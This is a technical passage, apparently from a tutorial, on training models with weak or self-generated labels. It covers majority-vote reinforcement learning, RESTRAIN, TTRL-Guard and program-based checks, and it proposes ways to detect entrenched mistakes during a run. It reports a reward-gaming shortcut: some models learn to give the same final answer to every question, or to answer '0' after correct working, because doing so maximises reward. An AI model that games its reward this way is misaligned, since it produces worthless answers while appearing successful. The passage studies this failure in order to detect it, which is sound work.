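"Meta Pseudo Labels" tested its method on two interlocking half-moons of 2,000 points, only six of them labelled. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling misclassified half of the points, including some of the labelled ones, while the new method separated the moons. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the new method reached 96.1% accuracy, against 94.5% for the semi-supervised method that helped train its teacher. On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, it reached 73.9%, against 68.1%.

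The independent evidence comes from the correct labels, not the second network. The method can remove mistakes that affect the labelled examples, as can the trusted labels that Arazo and colleagues put in every batch, but a mistake about refund stories would survive if none of the labelled reviews involved a refund. If the feedback used weak labels, the teacher would learn to produce whatever labels made the student imitate the weak supervisor.

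### Attempts with language models

Burns and colleagues tried several related ideas in weak-to-strong training, mostly without success. Taking a moving average of the student's parameters during training did not help, and neither did a loss that rewarded the student for giving the same answer to an input and its own rephrasing of it. The second result is discouraging because the theorem of Wei and colleagues relies on this kind of consistency to correct scattered mistakes. A rephrasing may be so close to the original that the student mislabels both.

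They also kept only the weak labels the supervisor was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The filter discards at least 80% of the examples, so nothing directly corrects the student's mistakes on those. Liu and colleagues had more success retraining on examples the student was confident about, but they kept a larger share of the data.

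Generalized cross-entropy, stronger weight decay, dropout and random noise added to the weak labels brought no gains either. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune these methods, so some might work with more tuning. For chess puzzles, their best method was a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling examples for the next. A chain avoids a wide gap between any supervisor and its student, but each intermediate model can pass new mistakes to the next as weak labels.

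### Reweighting the model's own votes

*TTRL* (2025), the version of majority-vote training that later studies use as a baseline, trains the model directly on a benchmark's unlabelled questions. Sampling more responses per question does not correct a wrong majority, so two later methods change how the votes count.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, made three changes:

- **All answers count.** Every distinct answer serves as a pseudo-label, with a weight that depends on its share of the votes.
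- **Low consensus brings a penalty.** If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, training makes all the responses to that question less likely.
- **Uncertain questions count less.** Each question has a fixed weight, based on how well the model's responses agreed before training.

The first change helps a correct answer in the minority. Suppose a wrong answer has 40% of the votes, the correct one has 30%, and ten rare answers have 3% each. The table compares the scores GRPO, the training method described earlier, would give each response. For simplicity, the weights in the last column are proportional to vote share, whereas Yu and colleagues used a bell-shaped function of vote share.

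| Answer | Share of votes | Score with a majority vote | Score with weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 40% | +1.22 | +0.24 |
| Correct answer | 30% | −0.82 | +0.08 |
| Each rare answer | 3% | −0.82 | −0.40 |

The update no longer lowers the correct answer's probability, but it still favours the wrong answer. Weighting the answers slows the shift towards the wrong one, which gives training on other questions more time to reverse it.

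Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four mathematics and two science benchmarks. It averaged 38.0% before training, 42.2% after training on majority votes, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with correct labels. The last two scores are close only because of the science benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, the model averaged 46.1% with RESTRAIN and 49.0% with correct labels. A second model averaged 30.6% across all six benchmarks with majority votes, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with correct labels.

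Weighting the answers mattered most. Without it, training collapsed and the Qwen model's average fell to 37.5%, slightly below where it started. Without the penalty for low consensus, the average was 42.1%.

RESTRAIN applies its penalty to questions where the model is unsure. If nearly all responses to a question share a mistake, that question gets no penalty and one of the largest weights, so the method reinforces the model's most confident mistakes most strongly.

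Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tried to step in before correct answers disappear from the vote. On mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Their method, TTRL-Guard, watches how often each question's majority answer changes:

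1. While the answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward for the majority answer. It also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
2. Once a contested question settles on one answer, the method skips some of the updates on it, so that a possible mistake hardens more slowly.

Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.3% with ordinary majority votes to 45.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 57.6% to 59.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one, and from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model. Lin and colleagues also report that the share of problems on which the Llama model got substantially worse during training fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

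That last result is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report that ordinary majority votes damaged 53.8% of the problems, with an average loss of 63 points on those problems. These losses would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points. Only 0.2% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, and no other group improved on average, yet the model's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The figures may come from different checkpoints or count different things. The gains in accuracy are therefore better evidence for the method than the fall in damaged problems.

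TTRL-Guard can protect a correct answer that is still competing for the majority. If a wrong answer leads from the start, the majority never changes, and the method only multiplies that answer's reward by 0.85. An unchallenged correct answer gets the same reduction. Lin and colleagues found the method most useful where the model initially answered 30% to 70% of questions correctly. Its settings may need tuning for each dataset.

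### Checking answers with a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from outside the vote. A verifier language model reads the question and one response, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the response, that response gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as before.

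In the earlier batch of 32 responses, 18 shared a wrong answer and 10 were correct. If the check confirms three of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, the correct answer wins by 22 votes to 18. If it also confirms one of the wrong responses, the vote is tied at 22.

The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 4 points. On MATH-500, checking changed the majority answer on 12.9% of questions but raised the same model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Many of the changes therefore probably did not help.

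A separate model is not always needed to write the checking programs. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, in per cent, when the model being trained wrote them itself and when a small coding model did.

| Model being trained | Majority vote | Checks by the same model | Checks by the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
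| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The two larger models kept nearly all the gain when they checked their own responses. The independent evidence must therefore come mainly from running the program, because an interpreter does arithmetic correctly regardless of the model's errors. The coding model solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems by itself, so a verifier doesn't have to be good at a task if it can translate it into code. The first model reached 18.3% when a verifier of the same size judged the responses without running code.

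The clearest result came from logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. An exact solver can check answers to these puzzles. A small Qwen model started at 52.1% and fell to 48.6% after training on its own majority answers. With the solver's checks, it reached 78.5%.

A check can also lose its independence when the verifier copies the answer it is supposed to test. Liao and colleagues tried a verifier with half a billion parameters, which often wrote a program that only printed the response's answer and so confirmed it whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy with this verifier was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain majority voting. Even the coding model in the main experiment accepted only about half of the correct responses from the Qwen mathematics model. This may be why giving extra votes to responses that passed the check worked better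 than discarding every response that failed it.

Running code removes calculation errors, but it does not remove a misreading of the question if the verifier makes the same error. Programs also cannot check many tasks, such as judging the tone of a review. The check has to come early enough, because extra votes cannot select a correct answer that the model no longer produces.

The same idea could be used to settle disagreements under the confidence loss, though none of these studies tried it. The researcher would set $\alpha$ to 0 for examples where a check supports the supervisor, and use the student's answer as the target where it supports the student. On a yes-or-no task, this is better than always trusting the student only if the check is right more often than the student in these disagreements. If the student is right in 65% of them, a check that is right in 60% would make the targets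 less accurate. The researcher can compare the two by running the check on disagreements that a trusted person has already labelled.

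## Recognising entrenched mistakes during a training run

Many tasks have no program that can check the answers, so some of the student's own mistakes will usually end up among its training targets. Whoever runs the training then has to notice when those mistakes become entrenched. The curves that training software plots by default are little help, because the model's confidence, its agreement with itself and its training reward all rise as it settles on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

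### Why the usual curves look healthy

He et al. deliberately produced a stark example of entrenched mistakes. They had a small Qwen model answer 1,024 mathematics problems eight times each, rewarded the majority answers, and then made 1,024 updates on those same rewards without generating new responses. The reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

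The training reward can be misleading even when the labels don't come from the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the labels of up to 90% of the training problems. On mathematics, a Llama model's training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, but its test accuracy was worse once half of the labels were wrong.

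Test accuracy is a better guide, but it can rise while mistakes become permanent. Suppose a model gives many responses to each of 100 questions. A single response is right 30% of the time, and the majority answer is right on 40 questions. The table compares two possible outcomes of training on majority votes.

| | Before training | Each question's first majority takes over | One answer to every question |
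|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 30% | 40% | Near 0% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 40% | 40% | Near 0% |
| Responses that match the majority | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column shows what the convergence theorem predicts. Accuracy has risen by 10 points, and the model is now certain of 60 wrong answers. Hardening by itself brings accuracy to the level of the first majority answers, where it plateaus. A fall to near zero means that the model has also lost answers it used to get right. Someone who waits for accuracy to fall will therefore miss hardening that happens without this loss.

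### Runs that rose and then fell

He and colleagues followed this process over long runs. They trained the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using 64 problems per step and eight responses to each problem. For comparison, they trained a second version with correct labels. They tested both versions on problems from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions, averaging over 32 responses per problem.

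Early in training, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct labels on all three tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. When He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the number of responses per problem, accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

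Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had already seen a similar collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on the same collection of problems. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on correct labels eventually reached. Then accuracy fell just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics.

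*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder version of the same shortcut, in which a model trained on majority votes worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer. The model's responses also became short, whereas training on correct labels made them longer.

He et al. attribute the collapse to training that sharpens whatever the model already prefers. That explains the early gains and the permanent mistakes, but not the loss of correct answers. One possible explanation for the loss is the shortcut that Shafayat et al. found. Mistakes that share a pattern could also spread to questions the model used to get right. Either way, mistakes are already hardening well before accuracy starts to fall.

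Entropy, a common measure of how varied a model's text is, gives conflicting signals. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster under majority votes than under correct labels, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote text with very high entropy. The variety of final answers is a better signal because the reward depends only on those answers.

### Runs that levelled off or started too low

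Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, recorded a run that looks more like the middle column of the table. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, once with majority votes and once with correct labels. The share of responses that matched the majority rose much faster with majority votes. Soon after it reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority votes and to 62.7% with correct labels. Because the model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems, the 62.7% probably includes memorized answers.

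They then gave less weight to questions on which the model produced very few different answers. Combined with a better voting method, this slowed the rise in agreement and kept it well below its former ceiling, but accuracy reached only 23.5%. With only 30 problems, that gain is too small to mean much. Other models sometimes gained more, but this case shows that lower agreement does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

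Accuracy can also start too low for its fall to serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The majority answers, which served as labels, were almost all wrong throughout, yet the share of responses that matched them rose until it approached 1. This rising agreement with wrong labels is the evidence of entrenchment.

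The same model lost far more accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, falling from 39.5% to 10.9% after ordinary training on majority votes. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the final score is about what a model would get by always choosing the same letter. Wang and colleagues report the last checkpoint of each run instead of the best one, because nobody knows in advance when the decline will start.

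### How mistakes can harden while test scores improve

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random and trained the model on each one separately for 100 rounds. The reward was the average log-probability of the model's own response. Like a majority vote, this reward favours what the model was already likely to produce. They then checked the model's answer when it always picked the most likely next word.

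Of the 25 answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became surer of its first answer. The outcome depended mostly on whether the response with the highest reward was correct, so a wrong first answer could change if the model also produced a correct response that received a higher reward. With so few problems, the true rate of change could be from about 4% to 30%.

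Another experiment seems to contradict this. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the majority answer among 64 responses was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, then trained the model on the majority answers. One or two of these answers were correct by chance in a few early steps, but none were correct after 100 steps. Yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

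Both results can hold because they concern different problems. On the 32 training problems, the mistakes became more entrenched, as expected from the single-problem study. The improvement came on other problems, where becoming more decisive helps if the model's most probable answer is already right. He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of six problems it mostly got wrong, and each time two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But those two had also become correct when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct.

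Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's beliefs. Rahman and colleagues note that random or incorrect rewards have sometimes worked as well as correct ones, and training can also improve scores by teaching a model the expected answer format. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help separate these explanations.

Stability also depended on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 randomly chosen problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on 32 problems moved the model only about half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as training on 512. He et al. suggest that a model can memorize a few answers through small, local changes. A small training set may therefore protect the model's other abilities, but it does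 not correct mistakes on the set itself, as the AIME 2025 run also shows.

Some of the trusted labels used for monitoring must therefore be for examples in the training data, because a good score on an outside benchmark is not enough. The student must never train on those labels.

### What to measure during a run

The runs above suggest a procedure for a student that learns from a weak supervisor:

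1. Before the student's own answers begin to count, save its predictions and the supervisor's.
2. Get trusted labels for about 200 random examples and 200 on which the two models disagree. The labels from an earlier audit of disagreements can serve here. Draw about half of each group from the training data and half from data that the student will not see.
3. Score both groups at every checkpoint, always on the same examples.
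4. Record how confident the student is, how often its answers change and how evenly they are spread over the possible answers.
5. Train a second copy for a short time on weak labels alone and score it in the same way.

Randomly chosen examples are good for detecting a collapse in accuracy. With 200 examples and accuracy near 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way, so a fall of 20 points is obvious but a fall of 2 or 3 points is not. Dozens of checkpoints will also produce a few low readings by chance, so a small fall should appear at two checkpoints in a row before it is treated as real.

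The initial disagreements are better for detecting entrenchment. Suppose the student is right in 120 of 200 initial disagreements and wrong in the other 80. The table shows three ways the run might end.

| | Healthy run | Entrenched run | Copying run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially right and still right (of 120) | 112 | 114 | 62 |
| Initially wrong and now right (of 80) | 38 | 3 | 55 |
| Total right (of 200) | 150 | 117 | 117 |

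The last two students have the same score but opposite problems. The entrenched student has kept nearly all its own mistakes, so the mixing weight is probably too high or the warm-up too short. The copying student now repeats the supervisor's errors on half of the examples where it had correctly disagreed, and would probably do better with a higher weight or a shorter warm-up.

Some mistakes would survive any kind of training, and the second copy helps identify whether the confidence term is to blame. If the copy corrects 35 of the 80 mistakes and the main student corrects only 3 in the same number of steps, the confidence term is probably preventing the main student from correcting more. If the copy also corrects only 3, the weak labels are not enough to change those answers, and lowering the mixing weight will do little.

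A run with majority-vote rewards has no supervisor, but the same idea works with the model's own first majority answers. Wang and colleagues used the problems that the initial majority vote solved as a fixed reference set. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, their Llama model ended up solving about 90% of the reference set, along with some problems outside it. The total number of solved problems would not have shown the loss of the other roughly 10%. To find entrenched mistakes, one would also track the problems that the initial majority vote got wrong.

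For those problems, there is a more sensitive measure than whether the label is right. He and colleagues define reward accuracy as the share of responses that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the correct label. If the majority answer is wrong and has a share $p$ of the responses, and the correct answer has a share $c$, then

$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1-p-c$$

When the label is wrong, the only responses that get the correct reward, 0, are those with a different wrong answer. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the correct reward. In a batch of 32 where 18 responses share the label's wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 have other wrong answers, it is 12.5%. If instead 4 responses share the label's wrong answer and the other 28 are wrong in different ways, it is 87.5%. Reward accuracy falls to 0 as the shared mistake spreads to every response,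 so it shows how entrenched the mistake is.

### Using collapse as a pilot test

He and colleagues also used the timing of the collapse to test, with little compute, how much a model stands to gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct labels. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, nearly every response matches the majority answer and is wrong. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later when trained on majority votes tended to gain more from training with correct labels.

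Updating the model on one problem at a time made the test faster, because it brings on the collapse sooner. The whole comparison used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on correct labels. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, three of them by step 22 and the other four after step 110. Because they fall into two such separate groups, the correlation may show little more than that one group trains better than the other.

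The test also needs labels. He and colleagues say it requires no ground truth, but they calculate reward accuracy from the correct answers. Trusted labels for about a hundred of the pilot problems should be enough to notice when reward accuracy approaches zero, though He and colleagues did not test a smaller set.

The pilot should use the student that will do the real training. In the reported runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter version. A pilot on a smaller model could therefore make training look safer than it is. The step count is useful only for comparing models under identical settings, because the number of responses and updates changes it a great deal. Finally, the test predicts how well a model learns from correct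 rewards, which is not quite the same as how many of its own mistakes it would entrench.

### How to respond to each sign

The speed at which agreement rises is the easiest sign to record, but also the easiest to misread. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight correctly labelled problems and measured how many steps the training reward took to reach 99% of its highest value. A small Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps and had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then, while a Llama model took 55 steps and had gained 10.8. Rahman and colleagues interpret the fast rise as memorization. Since the labels were correct, a fast rise alone is not evidence of wrong labels. When He and colleagues trained on 32 random problems, agreement also rose quickly to nearly 1, but accuracy stayed high.

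| Sign | What it detects | What it misses | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on random trusted examples | Collapse, or growing imitation of the supervisor | Mistakes that were there from the start | Return to the best checkpoint, then use the initial disagreements to find the cause |
| The student corrects few of its initial mistakes | Entrenchment where the two models disagreed | Mistakes that both models share | Go back to before the confidence term took hold, and lower its weight or lengthen the warm-up |
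| Agreement rises unusually fast | Memorization, or votes that will soon have nothing left to teach | Whether the agreed answers are right | Score the trusted examples at once, but don't stop for this reason alone |
| Unrelated questions get the same final answer | A shortcut that earns reward without solving the task | Separate mistakes on separate questions | Stop, and return to a checkpoint from before the pattern appeared |
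| Reward and distance from the starting model jump together | The start of a sudden collapse | Slow hardening | Stop, and score the checkpoints on both sides of the jump |
| A pilot run collapses early | A student whose confidence is a poor guide to correctness | Which answers are wrong | Choose another student, or rely on outside labels |

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop training, and the later runs offer no good substitute. Stopping early preserves the best score so far, but it does not undo mistakes that became entrenched before that point. When training uses majority votes, agreement among the votes also helps to decide when to add any outside labels or checks, which must be added before the correct responses disappear.

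Reward accuracy can recover after a drop. He et al. trained Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles, using each model's own checks of its solutions as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a solution to these puzzles is much easier than finding one, so the reward had a way to recover that a majority vote lacks.

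### Which signs carry over to a confidence loss

Nearly all of these runs used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A classifier trained with the auxiliary confidence loss differs in that it gives one probability per example and weak labels influence its training throughout.

The trusted examples can be used here unchanged, although no one appears to have tracked the same disagreements from the start of the confidence term to the end of training in a published run. Arazo and colleagues measured how certain image classifiers were of their wrong predictions. That measure also applies directly, but it needs labels too.

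Agreement between repeated responses has no direct equivalent for a classifier, which gives the same output each time. The closest substitute is probably the number of answers that change between checkpoints. If that number falls much faster in the student trained with the confidence term than in the copy trained on weak labels alone, the student is settling on its answers early. Checking whether those answers are mistakes still requires the trusted labels.

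In the one-example calculation with a weak label of 0.8 and a mixing weight of 0.75, a student that answers "yes" ends at 0.95, while one that answers "no" ends at 0.2, which is 0.8 confidence in "no". Average confidence therefore rises even in a healthy run, and the student can be less confident in an entrenched mistake than in a typical correct answer. Labelling can instead focus on examples where the student's prediction has stopped moving on the opposite side of 1/2 from the weak label, because the student's own term is probably holding it there. A person still has to tell which of these are entrenched mistakes and which are correct disagreements with the weak label.

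With a fixed threshold, a student that gives the same answer to everything would be easy to spot, because its share of "yes" answers would drift away from the share in the weak labels. The batch-median threshold hides this sign, because the student's answers can stay balanced even if it is wrong about every refund story.

The model collapse step is the hardest to transfer. A weak label limits how certain the student can become in its own answer, so there may be no sudden collapse whose timing can be measured. A more suitable pilot would briefly train two copies, one with the planned mixing weight and one with a weight of zero, and compare how many of the initial mistakes each corrects. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it needs no labels beyond those already required for monitoring.
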